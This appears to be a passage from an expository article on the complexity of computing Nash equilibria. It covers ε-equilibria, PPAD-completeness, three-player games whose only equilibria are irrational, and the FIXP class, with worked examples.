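# Exact and approximate Nash equilibria: irrational solutions, ε-equilibria and hardness at a constant ε

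## What is a Nash equilibrium, and what does it mean to compute one?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategy for each player, possibly random, from which no player can gain by deviating alone. John Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has at least one. Economists use equilibria to predict how people and firms will behave, so it matters in practice how hard an equilibrium is to find. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009) argued in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* that these predictions lose much of their credibility if no efficient algorithm can find the equilibrium, since groups of rational players are unlikely to be more powerful than computers.

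### A game with three equilibria

A finite game has finitely many players, a finite list of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (Roughgarden, 2018) gives the example of two friends choosing a restaurant. Alice prefers Italian food and Bob prefers Thai, but both would rather eat together than alone. In each cell below, Alice's payoff comes first.

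| | Bob: Italian | Bob: Thai |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: Italian** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice: Thai** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If both players go to the Italian restaurant, neither gains by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium. The same holds if both go to the Thai restaurant.

In a third equilibrium, both players choose at random. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and the players draw their actions independently. A player's expected payoff is the average of their payoffs in the table, weighted by the probability of each cell. Suppose Bob chooses Italian with probability q. Alice then expects 2q from Italian and 1 − q from Thai. These are equal when q = 1/3, so any mixture is a best response for her. If she chooses Italian with probability 2/3, Bob is also indifferent, and neither can gain by changing strategy. Each expects only 2/3, less than the 1 they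 would get from eating together at their less preferred restaurant, and they eat apart with probability 5/9.

Computing an equilibrium of this game means outputting any one of the three. Finding an equilibrium with another property, such as a good payoff for Alice, is a different and often harder problem.

### Allowing some slack

An ε-equilibrium relaxes the definition by letting each player leave a little on the table. Write uᵢ(x) for player i's expected payoff when everyone follows the strategy profile x, and uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ) for what i would expect from switching to action a while the others stay put. The profile x is an ε-equilibrium if

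uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(x) + ε for every player i and every action a.

Setting ε = 0 gives back the Nash equilibrium. Checking single actions is enough, because the payoff from a mixture is an average of the payoffs from its actions and cannot exceed the best of them. (Terminology varies: Daskalakis and colleagues keep the name "ε-Nash equilibrium" for a stricter version, in which every action that a player uses must itself be nearly optimal.)

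The size of ε is meaningful only relative to the scale of the payoffs. Multiplying all payoffs by 100 leaves the equilibria unchanged but makes every possible gain 100 times larger, so a profile that was a 0.01-equilibrium may now be only a 1-equilibrium. The usual remedy is to subtract each player's lowest payoff and divide by the gap between their highest and lowest, which puts all payoffs between 0 and 1. An ε of 0.01 then means 1% of that gap. Roughgarden instead scales payoffs to run from −1 to 1, where a slack of ε is equivalent to ε/2 on the scale from 0 to 1.

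In the restaurant game, scaling halves every payoff. If we round the mixed equilibrium to two decimals, Alice chooses Italian and Bob chooses Thai, each with probability 0.67. Alice then expects 0.33 from Italian, 0.335 from Thai and 0.33165 from her mixture. She could gain 0.00335 by always choosing Thai, and Bob could gain the same by always choosing Italian. The rounded profile is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, but it is an ε-equilibrium for every ε of at least 0.00335.

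### Existence without a method

Nash's theorem holds for any finite number of players and actions, provided that players may randomise. One of his proofs uses a rule for adjusting strategies. For each action j of a player, let gⱼ be the amount by which j beats the player's current expected payoff, or zero if it does not. The rule replaces the probability xⱼ by

(xⱼ + gⱼ) / (1 + the sum of all the player's g's).

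The rule shifts probability from the other actions to those that do better than average. If Alice and Bob each start by choosing with a fair coin, then with the original payoffs Alice's expected payoff is 1 from Italian, 1/2 from Thai and 3/4 overall. The rule raises her probability of Italian from 1/2 to (1/2 + 1/4)/(1 + 1/4) = 3/5.

If the rule leaves a profile unchanged, that profile is an equilibrium. Among the actions a player uses, at least one does no better than the player's average, so its g is zero. Its probability stays the same only if the denominator is 1. Every g is then zero, so no action beats the average. At least one profile stays unchanged because, by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every continuous function from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself has a fixed point.

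Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but doesn't show how to find it, and applying the rule repeatedly may not converge. A later combinatorial proof of the theorem suggests a search procedure, but Daskalakis and colleagues point out that it takes exponential time, as must any method that treats the function as a black box and only evaluates it at chosen points. Two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, have enough structure for linear programming to find an equilibrium quickly. For two-player games in general, the Lemke–Howson algorithm always reaches an exact equilibrium, but in the worst case it needs exponentially many steps.

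### What the computer reads and writes

Whether a computation is "fast" or "slow" depends on the model of computation. In the standard model, which goes back to Alan Turing, a machine reads a finite string of symbols, works in elementary steps and halts with another finite string as its output. Whole numbers are written in binary, so a million takes 20 bits, and a fraction is written as a pair of whole numbers. Running time is the number of operations on bits, so arithmetic takes longer on long numbers than on short ones. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time stays below some fixed power of the length of the input, and complexity theorists use this as their working definition of an efficient algorithm.

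The answer has to fit in a finite string. Two-player games with whole-number payoffs always have at least one equilibrium whose probabilities are fractions not much longer than the description of the game. In some three-player games, however, every equilibrium involves irrational probabilities. Daskalakis and colleagues therefore state the problem with an accuracy requirement. The input is a game and a whole number A, and the output is a profile with slack at most 1/A. Some profile with fractional probabilities always meets this requirement, because rounding an exact equilibrium to a fine enough grid adds very little slack.

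Because A is written in binary, a short input can specify high accuracy. Adding 100 bits to A divides the permitted slack by about 10³⁰. An algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to A therefore takes exponential time in the length of its input, while one whose running time grows with the number of digits in A could still be polynomial.

The format of the game matters as much as the format of the numbers. A full payoff table for m players with n actions each has m × nᵐ entries, so a game with two players and 100 actions each takes 20,000 numbers, while one with thirty players and only two actions each takes about 32 billion. Large games are therefore practical to write down only when they have some structure that shortens the description. In a graphical game, each player's payoff depends only on the player's own action and those of a few neighbours in a network. If each of the thirty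 players has three neighbours, each player needs a table of only 16 numbers, for a total of 480. A polymatrix game takes even fewer numbers, because each player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from separate two-player games with the neighbours.

Whether a running time counts as fast therefore depends on how the game is described. A procedure that takes a billion steps on the thirty-player game is fast relative to a table with 32 billion entries but very slow relative to a list of 480. A hardness result for many-player games has to specify which description it assumes. Goldberg (2011), in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*, reports that for most of the standard compact formats, finding an equilibrium is no harder in principle than it is for two-player tables. The exception he discusses is a very general format in which a Boolean circuit computes the payoffs. Finding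 an equilibrium in that format falls outside the class of search problems whose answers are easy to check.

### Why NP-completeness is the wrong yardstick

The usual way to show that a problem is hard is to prove it NP-complete. NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a list of 300 names is easy, but nobody knows how to find one much faster than by trying every group of 300. Tens of thousands of such problems are equivalent, in that a fast algorithm for any one would yield fast algorithms for all the others.

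A reduction from problem X to problem Y consists of two polynomial-time procedures. The first turns any instance of X into an instance of Y, and the second turns any solution of that Y instance back into a solution of the original. Y is then at least as hard as X, up to a polynomial factor.

Checking a proposed ε-equilibrium of a two-player game is easy too. One computes what each action would earn against the opponent's mixture and compares the results. But unlike the search for 300 mutual friends, the search for an equilibrium always succeeds. Nimrod Megiddo and Christos Papadimitriou showed that this almost certainly rules out NP-completeness. Suppose that satisfiability, the NP-complete problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, reduced to finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. The reduction would consist of two procedures. The first would turn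 every formula into a game, and the second would turn any equilibrium of that game into either a satisfying assignment or the verdict that none exists.

If a formula cannot be satisfied, its game still has an equilibrium with a short description. Anyone given that equilibrium can rebuild the game, check that it is an equilibrium, and run the second procedure to learn that the formula has no solution. The equilibrium would therefore be a short, checkable proof of that fact. If every unsatisfiable formula had such a proof, NP and co-NP, two classes that complexity theorists believe to be different, would be equal. According to Goldberg, they regard this as almost as unlikely as P = NP, the possibility that every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve.

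The argument fails when the answer can be "no". For example, finding an equilibrium that guarantees a player a given payoff is NP-complete, because one may not exist.

The class TFNP, short for "total functions in NP", consists of the problems in NP whose every instance has a solution. It includes finding an equilibrium and factoring a whole number. TFNP does not seem to have a hardest problem, so finding an equilibrium probably can't be shown to be one. Problems in the class have solutions for unrelated reasons, topological for games and number-theoretic for factoring, and nobody has found a common form for them. In the early 1990s, Papadimitriou got around this by sorting the problems by the kind of argument that proves a solution exists.

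### The end of the line

The argument that an equilibrium exists uses a finite directed graph in which every node has at most one incoming arrow and at most one outgoing arrow. Such a graph consists of separate paths, closed loops and isolated nodes. A node with an outgoing arrow but no incoming one starts a path, and that path must end at another node.

An example graph has eight nodes, labelled with the three-bit strings from 000 to 111. Arrows form one path from 000 to 101 to 011 to 110, and a second path from 001 to 100. The remaining nodes, 010 and 111, point at each other and form a loop. Given that 000 is the start of a path, the task is to find any other node where a path starts or ends. The three solutions are 110, 001 and 100. The number of solutions is always odd, because each path has two ends and the given start doesn't count as a solution. Nondegenerate games, such as the restaurant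 game, also have an odd number of equilibria.

The End-of-Line problem can be solved by inspection when the graph has eight nodes. It becomes difficult because the graph is given implicitly by a pair of circuits, S and P, which take a node's label and compute a candidate successor and a candidate predecessor. An arrow runs from x to y when S(x) = y and P(y) = x. Circuits small enough to print on a few pages can describe a graph on 300-bit labels, which has about 10⁹⁰ nodes. Checking whether a given node is a solution takes only a few evaluations of the circuits, but finding a solution by trying every label or following the path from the known start can take exponentially many steps.

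PPAD is the class of total search problems that reduce to End-of-Line. To show that finding an ε-equilibrium is in PPAD, Daskalakis and colleagues divide the space of strategy profiles into tiny cells and label each grid point according to which probability Nash's rule would lower the most. The labels link cells into paths, one of which starts at a known cell. At any other end of a path, the rule hardly moves any point in the cell, so every point there is an ε-equilibrium.

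A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if End-of-Line also reduces to it. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding an equilibrium of a three-player game is PPAD-complete when the accuracy is given in binary, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon extended the result to two players. A polynomial-time algorithm for either case would therefore solve every problem in PPAD, including the search for approximate Brouwer fixed points. Nash used a fixed-point theorem to prove that equilibria exist, and completeness shows that finding them is as hard as finding fixed points in general.

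PPAD-completeness does not prove that a fast algorithm is impossible. If P = NP, every problem in PPAD is easy, and Computational Complexity noted in December 2026 that whether P = NP is still open. Even if P ≠ NP, PPAD could still be easy. Goldberg accepts the criticism that PPAD-completeness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness, partly because researchers know of only a handful of PPAD-complete problems but thousands of NP-complete ones. Other evidence gives good reason to doubt that a polynomial-time algorithm exists, though it is not a proof. General circuits seem hard to analyze, and an algorithm that can only query S and P, without looking inside them, provably needs exponential time. Roughgarden adds that sufficiently strong cryptographic assumptions imply that PPAD is hard.

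Completeness is also a statement about the worst case, so many individual games may still be easy. It doesn't establish how slow the best algorithm must be, since "no polynomial-time algorithm" is a weaker claim than "exponential time". That difference became relevant in October 2026, when OpenAI announced a refutation, found by its model, of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that satisfiability needs fully exponential time. The new algorithm is no help in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. Satisfiability remains NP-complete and has no known polynomial-time algorithm.

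## Why can a game with whole-number payoffs have only irrational equilibria?

Irrational numbers, such as √2, cannot be written as fractions of whole numbers. A two-player game with whole-number payoffs always has an equilibrium in which every probability is such a fraction, but a three-player game may not. This is because a player with one opponent weights each payoff by a single probability, while a player with two opponents weights it by a product of two, and equations that contain products of unknowns can have irrational solutions.

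### Two players: linear conditions

The support of a mixed strategy is the set of actions that it uses with positive probability. At an equilibrium, all the actions in a player's support earn the same expected payoff and no other action earns more, since otherwise the player could gain by shifting probability to a better action. Suppose we know both supports at some equilibrium of a two-player game, but not the probabilities. Write aᵢⱼ for player 1's payoff when player 1 chooses i and player 2 chooses j, yⱼ for the probability that player 2 chooses j, and v for player 1's expected payoff. Then

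Σⱼ aᵢⱼyⱼ = v for every action i in player 1's support, and

Σⱼ aᵢⱼyⱼ ≤ v for every other action i.

The yⱼ must also add up to 1, with none negative and none positive outside player 2's support. These conditions are all linear, because the unknowns never multiply each other. A matching system with player 2's payoffs determines player 1's probabilities. (Each player's payoffs fix the opponent's mixture, just as Alice's indifference between the restaurants fixed Bob's q at 1/3.)

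The solutions of each system form a polytope, a bounded region with flat faces and corners. Each corner is the only solution of some set of linear equations with whole-number coefficients. Solving them takes only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so the corner's coordinates are fractions. Any corner of one polytope, paired with any corner of the other, is an equilibrium. A corner may give an action in the support probability zero, but the remaining actions are still best responses. In *Nash Equilibria with Irradical Probabilities*, Orzech and Rinard (2025) state the slightly stronger result that every equilibrium of a two-player game with rational payoffs has a rational counterpart with the same support.

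These fractions are also short enough to write down. If each player has n actions and every payoff is at most M in absolute value, Cramer's rule, which solves linear equations using determinants, implies that every numerator and denominator is below ((n + 1)M)ⁿ⁺¹. For 100 actions each and payoffs up to 1,000, each numerator and denominator has at most 506 digits, which is short for a game whose payoff table has 20,000 entries.

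This does not make an equilibrium easy to find, because the argument assumes the supports are known, and two players with 100 actions each have about 10⁶⁰ possible pairs of supports. A game can also have irrational equilibria alongside the rational ones. If every payoff is zero, for example, any pair of strategies is an equilibrium, including one that uses an action with probability 1/√2. Nondegenerate games rule out ties of this kind, and *The Complexity of Computational Problems about Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Win-Lose Games* (2019) notes that deciding whether such a game has an irrational equilibrium is trivial.

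Rational probabilities can still be awkward to play. In *Randomness Requirements and Asymmetries in Nash Equilibria*, Orzech and Rinard (2023) define a measure of a probability distribution's complexity. They found two-player games with a single equilibrium, in which one player needs a distribution of exponential complexity while the other needs one of linear complexity.

### Three players: products of probabilities

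With a third player, who chooses action k with probability zₖ, player 1's expected payoff from action i becomes Σ aᵢⱼₖyⱼzₖ, summed over all pairs of opponents' actions. Knowing the supports still helps, because deleting the unused actions turns any equilibrium into a fully mixed one, in which every player uses every remaining action (*A vector bundle approach to Nash equilibria*, 2025). But the remaining conditions are polynomial equations, and in a game with m players a single term can multiply up to m − 1 probabilities, one from each opponent.

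No term multiplies two probabilities of the same player, so if we fix player 3's probabilities at rational values, players 1 and 2 face an ordinary two-player game, which has a rational equilibrium. Irrational numbers become unavoidable only because player 3's strategy must also be a best response to theirs.

Even then the solution may be rational. Portakal, in *Polynomial systems arising from Nash equilibria*, works through a game with three players who each have three actions. The equations have ten complex solutions. Two of these are real, and only one consists of positive probabilities. That one is rational, with player 1, for instance, using probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7.

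### A game whose only equilibrium is irrational

*Three-player game with a unique Nash solution in irrational strategies* is a small example from Gambit, an open-source software package for game theory. Player 1 chooses Top or Bottom, player 2 chooses Left or Right, and player 3 chooses strategy 1 or 2. Each cell lists the payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

| | Left, strategy 1 | Right, strategy 1 | Left, strategy 2 | Right, strategy 2 |
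|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 0, 2 | 0, 2, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 0 | 2, 0, 3 |

Let p, q and r be the probabilities of Top, Left and strategy 1. The expected payoffs are:

| Player | Action | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top | 3qr + q(1 − r) = q(1 + 2r) |
| 1 | Bottom | (1 − q)r + 2(1 − q)(1 − r) = (1 − q)(2 − r) |
| 2 | Left | (1 − p)r + 3(1 − p)(1 − r) = (1 − p)(3 − 2r) |
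| 2 | Right | 2pr + p(1 − r) = p(1 + r) |
| 3 | Strategy 1 | 2pq |
| 3 | Strategy 2 | 3(1 − p)(1 − q) |

Players 1 and 2 must both mix, whatever player 3 does. The factors 1 + 2r, 2 − r, 3 − 2r and 1 + r are positive for every r between 0 and 1. If player 1 always plays Top, player 2's best response is therefore Right, and player 1 would then rather play Bottom. If player 1 always plays Bottom, player 2's best response is Left, and player 1 would rather play Top. The same cycle rules out a player 2 who always makes the same choice. Both players mix only if both are indifferent, which requires

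q = (2 − r)/(3 + r) and p = (3 − 2r)/(4 − r).

If r is a fraction, so are p and q, as the two-player argument predicts.

Player 3 must mix as well. At r = 0 the formulas give p = 3/4 and q = 2/3, so strategy 1 would earn 1 while strategy 2 earns only 1/4. At r = 1 they give p = 1/3 and q = 1/4, and strategy 2 would earn 3/2 while strategy 1 earns 1/6. Player 3 would switch in both cases, so r lies strictly between 0 and 1 and player 3 is indifferent: 2pq = 3(1 − p)(1 − q). Substituting for p and q and clearing the denominators gives

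2(3 − 2r)(2 − r) = 3(1 + r)(1 + 2r), or 2r² + 23r − 9 = 0.

The expression 2r² + 23r − 9 rises steadily from −9 at r = 0 to 16 at r = 1, so it equals zero exactly once in between. The only equilibrium is

r = (√601 − 23)/4 ≈ 0.379, q = (√601 − 13)/24 ≈ 0.480, p = (53 − √601)/46 ≈ 0.619.

The square root of a whole number is either whole or irrational, and 601 falls between 24² = 576 and 25² = 625, so √601 is irrational. If any of the three probabilities were a fraction, √601 would be one too. Therefore, no list of fractions is an equilibrium of this game, and rounding the probabilities to three decimals gives only an ε-equilibrium.

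### From poker to Colonel Blotto

Irrational equilibria appeared as early as John Nash's 1951 paper *Non-Cooperative Games*, in a simplified three-player poker game that Nash solved with Lloyd Shapley. Each player pays an ante and receives one card, high or low with equal probability. The players take turns to open the betting or pass. Once someone opens, the other two either call, by matching the bet, or fold. Among the players who bet, those with the highest card share the pot. If nobody bets, the players take back their antes.

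As a table, the game would be large. Nash and Shapley, in *A Simple Three-Person Poker Game*, count 81, 100 and 256 pure strategies for the three players. They describe a player instead by the probability of betting in each of eight situations, which makes 24 unknowns. Folding a high card always loses money, for example, and arguments of this kind fix 20 of the unknowns at 0 or 1. When the ante equals the bet, the other four satisfy a system of polynomial equations with one solution between 0 and 1:

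| Player | Decision | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open with a high card | α = (21 − √321)/10 ≈ 0.308 |
| 2 | Open with a high card | (5 − 2α)/(5 + α) ≈ 0.826 |
| 2 | Open with a low card | (4α − 1)/(5 + α) ≈ 0.044 |
| 3 | Open with a low card after two passes | (5α + 1)/4 ≈ 0.635 |

Player 1 usually passes with a high card in order to call later, and player 3 bluffs often. With an ante of two chips, player 3 wins 0.243 chips per game on average, while player 1 loses 0.147 and player 2 loses 0.096. The game is zero-sum, but with three players its equilibrium probabilities are still irrational.

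Later examples are simpler. Bilò and Mavronicolas (2014) studied how hard it is to decide whether a game has a rational equilibrium, and whether it has an irrational one, in *Complexity of rational and irrational Nash equilibria*. They gave a three-player game with whole-number payoffs from 0 to 3 and a single equilibrium, in which the players choose their first actions with probabilities (25 − √409)/12, (13 + √409)/60 and (21 − √409)/2, or about 0.398, 0.554 and 0.388. Orzech and Rinard then found a game with payoffs of only 0, 1 and 2 whose unique equilibrium involves √13.

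Irrational equilibria also occur in games that were not designed to have them. In Colonel Blotto games, players divide a fixed number of troops among several battlefields. *The Complexity of Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Games with Player-Specific Values* (2026) gives an example with three players and three battlefields, where one player has three units and the others have one each. This game has an equilibrium involving √8689, with no other equilibrium nearby. It may have other equilibria further away, possibly rational ones, so the example is weaker than the poker game, which has no rational equilibrium.

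There may be no algorithm that can tell, for every game, whether it has a rational equilibrium. According to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), the question for three players is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a solution in rational numbers. As of 2024, nobody knew whether any algorithm, however slow, could solve that polynomial problem.

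### Probabilities that no formula with roots can express

The worked game, Bilò and Mavronicolas's game and the √13 game all have three players with two actions each, and the only irrational numbers in their equilibria come from square roots. Orzech and Rinard proved that every game of that size with whole-number payoffs has at least one equilibrium whose probabilities have the form a + b√c, where a, b and c are fractions.

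A game with whole-number payoffs can have only irrational equilibria because the equations for an equilibrium have few solutions. Each player's indifference condition involves everyone's probability except the player's own. Orzech and Rinard (2026), in *Nash Equilibria with Derangement Degree Probabilities*, count the solutions for m players with two actions each, assuming payoffs with no special pattern and including complex solutions. The number equals the number of ways to rearrange m objects so that none stays in its place. For three players there are two solutions, so each probability solves a quadratic equation. There are 9 for four players and 44 for five, so the equations can have much higher degree.

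High degree matters because the familiar formulas run out. Quadratic, cubic and quartic equations all have general solutions that use only arithmetic and roots, but from degree five on, some equations have solutions that no such formula can express. The solutions of x⁵ − x − 1 = 0 are an example. Orzech and Rinard constructed a four-player game with payoffs 0, 1 and 2 whose only equilibrium consists entirely of such numbers. Player 4's probability, about 0.320, solves

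5z⁶ − 44z⁵ + 143z⁴ − 163z³ + 85z² − 21z + 2 = 0.

This equation has a second solution between 0 and 1, about 0.423, but it would make player 3's probability greater than 1. In their five-player example, the equations have degree 26. They handle six or more players by combining copies of the two games, sometimes adding two players who must play the same mixed strategy as an existing player.

Orzech and Rinard's 2026 result shows that the maximum degree can be reached with any number of players from four up. For each number, some game with whole-number payoffs and two actions per player has a single equilibrium in which every probability is irrational. The lowest-degree polynomial with whole-number coefficients that has such a probability as a root is of degree 9 for four players, 44 for five and 265 for six, and all its coefficients are nonzero. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found the proof when given a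 statement of the result, and Orzech and Rinard checked it and wrote it out in full.

The proof starts from a game in which each player wants to match the next one, except the last, who wants to differ from the first. In the only equilibrium, every player chooses by flipping a fair coin. Small changes to the payoffs move this equilibrium slightly without creating a second one. Some of these changes keep all the payoffs as fractions and give polynomials of full degree. Multiplying the payoffs by a common denominator then makes them whole numbers.

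With ten players, the polynomial's degree is 1,334,961, although the payoff table has only 10,240 entries. But the proof doesn't bound the length of those entries, so it doesn't show that the polynomial is long compared with the description of the game.

### Building any polynomial into a game

These examples belong to a general pattern. A real algebraic variety is the set of all real points that satisfy given polynomial equations, such as a circle, a surface or a few separate points. Datta proved in *Universality of Nash Equilibria* (2003) that every real algebraic variety is isomorphic to the set of fully mixed equilibria of some three-player game. "Isomorphic" here allows bending, stretching and extra dimensions in which the solution can vary freely. The equilibria of a game can therefore form almost any shape, including the surface of a doughnut, perhaps thickened by the extra dimensions.

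The proof encodes a calculation in the players' indifference conditions. Datta lets a be player 1's probability of choosing the first action. Any polynomial in a can be evaluated by alternately multiplying by a and adding a constant, and Datta stores the intermediate results, rescaled to fit between 0 and 1, as probabilities of players 2 and 3. Each step multiplies probabilities of two different players, so the third player's indifference condition can enforce it.

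For the equation 2a² = 1, the method gives a game with two actions per player:

- Player 1 earns 1 from the first action if player 2 also plays their first, and 1 from the second action if player 3 plays their first.
- Player 2 earns 2 from the first action if both others play their first, and always earns 1 from the second.
- Player 3 earns 1 from the first action if player 1 plays their first, and 1 from the second action if player 2 plays their first.

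All other payoffs are zero. If the players choose their first actions with probabilities a, b and c, they are indifferent when b = c, 2ac = 1 and a = b. The only fully mixed equilibrium is therefore a = b = c = 1/√2. But the game also has a rational equilibrium, in which everyone plays their first action for certain. Player 2 would then earn 1 instead of 2 by switching, and the others would earn 1 either way. Datta's theorem covers only fully mixed equilibria, so by itself it doesn't show that a game can have only irrational equilibria.

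Orzech and Rinard raise a different objection, that an isomorphism preserves the shape of a set but not the numbers in it, so a single irrational point could correspond to a rational equilibrium. This is a fair objection to the general theorem, but Datta also proved a version for one unknown that preserves the numbers. Given a polynomial of degree d, it produces a three-player game in which player 1's probabilities at the fully mixed equilibria are exactly the polynomial's roots between 0 and 1. Player 1 has two actions, and the other two players have d/2 + 1 each, with d/2 rounded up.

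Vigeral and Viossat (2016), in *Semi-algebraic sets and equilibria of binary games*, removed the restriction to fully mixed equilibria by adding players. Two extra players can copy any probability x, so that the first plays Top with probability x in equilibrium. The first player earns x from Top and the second player's probability of Top from Bottom. The second earns the first player's probability of Top from Top and x from Bottom. If the first played Top with probability greater than x, the second would always play Top, but then the first would always play Bottom, a contradiction. A similar contradiction rules out a probability less than x. If x is replaced with a product of other players' probabilities, the first player plays Top with probability equal to that product, and further players can combine such products into polynomials.

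An algebraic number is a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients. For any algebraic number between 0 and 1, there is a game with whole-number payoffs and two actions per player in which player 1 plays one action with exactly that probability at every equilibrium. This requires a larger game, possibly with enormous payoffs.

Every game with whole-number payoffs has an equilibrium in which all the probabilities are algebraic numbers. The game's equilibria are the solutions of a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with whole-number coefficients, and any such system that has a solution has an algebraic one. Players therefore never need a probability like 1/π, which is not algebraic.

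An algorithm cannot print these irrational probabilities as fractions, but they are algebraic numbers, so it can specify each one exactly with a polynomial and an interval containing just one of its roots, both of which fit in a finite string. *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (Becker, Fries and colleagues, 2025) therefore goes too far in concluding from the irrational examples that no finite algorithm can compute an exact equilibrium in general.

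## Can a computer find an exact equilibrium at all?

A computer can find an exact equilibrium of any finite game with whole-number payoffs, giving any irrational probabilities as roots of polynomials, but this can take too much computation to be practical. With three or more players, the polynomials may be exponentially long, and shorter descriptions are hard to calculate with.

### Writing down an irrational answer

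Gambit's three-player game, whose only equilibrium involves √601, has a short exact answer. The probabilities p, q and r are the roots between 0 and 1 of

23p² − 53p + 24 = 0, 12q² + 13q − 9 = 0 and 2r² + 23r − 9 = 0.

Each equation has one root in that interval, so nine whole numbers and an interval specify the equilibrium completely.

A program can calculate with such a description. To check whether r is greater than 3/8, it evaluates 2r² + 23r − 9 at 3/8 and gets −3/32. The expression is negative below the root and positive above it, so r is greater than 3/8. Repeatedly halving the interval this way gives as many digits of r as needed. Programs can also add, multiply and compare numbers in this form.

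To find an equilibrium, a program can try every combination of supports. Each combination gives a system of polynomial equations and inequalities, and cylindrical algebraic decomposition determines whether that system has a real solution. The method eliminates the unknowns one at a time until only one is left, finds the roots of the remaining polynomials and works backwards from them. This divides the space of possible probabilities into finitely many cells. No polynomial in the system changes sign within a cell, so testing one point per cell is enough. By Nash's theorem, at least one combination has a solution, so the search always succeeds, though it may take extremely long.

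### When the payoffs are real numbers

The procedure relies on exact arithmetic with the payoffs, including tests of whether two numbers are equal. But a program can read an arbitrary real number only as a series of ever better approximations. Crook and Pauly explain in *The Weihrauch degree of finding Nash equilibria in multiplayer games* (2021) that no algorithm can find an equilibrium of every game when the payoffs are given this way.

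A single player with two actions is enough to show this. The player must choose the first action with probability 1 if it pays more and 0 if it pays less, but can use any probability if the payoffs are equal. Suppose an algorithm solves this problem, and run it on two equal payoffs. At some point it must give the first action's probability to within 1/4, which rules out either 0 or 1. Say it rules out 0. So far it has read only finitely many approximations to the payoffs, and these are also consistent with the second action paying slightly more. The algorithm would then give the same output, although the only correct probability is 0.

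The difficulty disappears if a small error is acceptable. A computer can read both payoffs to within ε/2 and choose the action with the higher reading, which always gives an ε-equilibrium.

Two-player games are already uncomputable in this sense, so irrational probabilities are not the cause. Pauly showed that solving them is equivalent to solving several equations of the form bx = a without knowing whether b is zero. If a and b are both zero, any x between 0 and 1 will do, but otherwise x must be a/b. Adding more players makes the problem only a little harder. Crook and Pauly proved that a game with any number of players can be solved by finding an equilibrium of one two-player game, using it to compute a second two-player game, and finding an equilibrium of that. A randomised algorithm can find equilibria without ever giving a wrong answer, but its chance of success has no guaranteed minimum.

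### Fixed points of arithmetic circuits

For whole-number payoffs, the question is how hard an exact equilibrium is to compute. PPAD can't measure this when the equilibria are irrational, because solutions to PPAD problems are finite strings. *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* (Etessami and Yannakakis, 2010) therefore defines a class of search problems whose solutions are real numbers.

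An arithmetic circuit starts from its inputs and some constant fractions. Each step adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two earlier values, or takes their maximum or minimum. FIXP is the class of problems that reduce to finding an exact fixed point of a continuous function given by such a circuit, where all inputs and outputs lie between 0 and 1. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists, but it may be irrational. For example, F(x) = x + 1/2 − x² takes values between 1/2 and 3/4 on this interval, and F(x) = x only when x² = 1/2, so its fixed point is 1/√2.

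Finding an equilibrium is in FIXP for any number of players, because Nash's adjustment rule uses only these operations. Etessami and Yannakakis proved that it is also FIXP-complete with three or more players. A polynomial-time procedure turns any such circuit into a three-player game, and scaling and shifting some of the probabilities in any equilibrium of that game by rational numbers gives a fixed point of the circuit. The class stays the same if roots are added to the allowed operations or division is removed.

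Removing multiplication of variables does change the class. If a circuit can multiply only by constants, its function is piecewise linear, so the equation F(x) = x splits into finitely many systems of linear equations, and at least one fixed point has coordinates that are short fractions. For example, the only fixed point of max(x/2, 1 − 2x) is 1/3. Etessami and Yannakakis called this restricted class Linear-FIXP and proved that it equals PPAD. *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (2026) uses this characterisation as the definition of PPAD.

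Two-player games fit into Linear-FIXP, but Nash's rule does not show this, because it involves division and multiplies the two players' probabilities together. Etessami and Yannakakis instead used a rule that adds each action's expected payoff to its probability, subtracts the same number t from every total, and replaces negative results with zero. They chose t so that the results add up to 1. If Alice and Bob both flip fair coins, Alice's totals are 1/2 + 1 = 3/2 for Italian and 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 for Thai. Then t = 3/4, and her new probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4.

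If the rule leaves a player's strategy unchanged, every action in use has expected payoff t and no other action has a higher one, so the strategy is a best response. To compute t, a circuit can first sort the totals using only maximum and minimum operations. For each k, it then adds the k largest totals, subtracts 1 and divides by k. The largest result is t. With two players, the expected payoffs are linear in the opponent's probabilities, so the rule is piecewise linear. With three players, the circuit would also have to multiply probabilities.

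This rule also proves one direction of Linear-FIXP = PPAD. Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, so if that problem is in Linear-FIXP, then all of PPAD is. For the other direction, a PPAD search can find a point close enough to a fixed point of a piecewise-linear function for linear programming to recover the fixed point exactly.

### Auctions with irrational equilibria

Exact equilibria can be equally hard to compute in markets. In one model of online advertising, each advertiser has fixed bids and a budget, and takes part in a set of auctions with some probability. The highest participating bidder for each item pays the second-highest participating bid. At equilibrium, no advertiser's expected spending exceeds their budget, and any advertiser with money left over always takes part.

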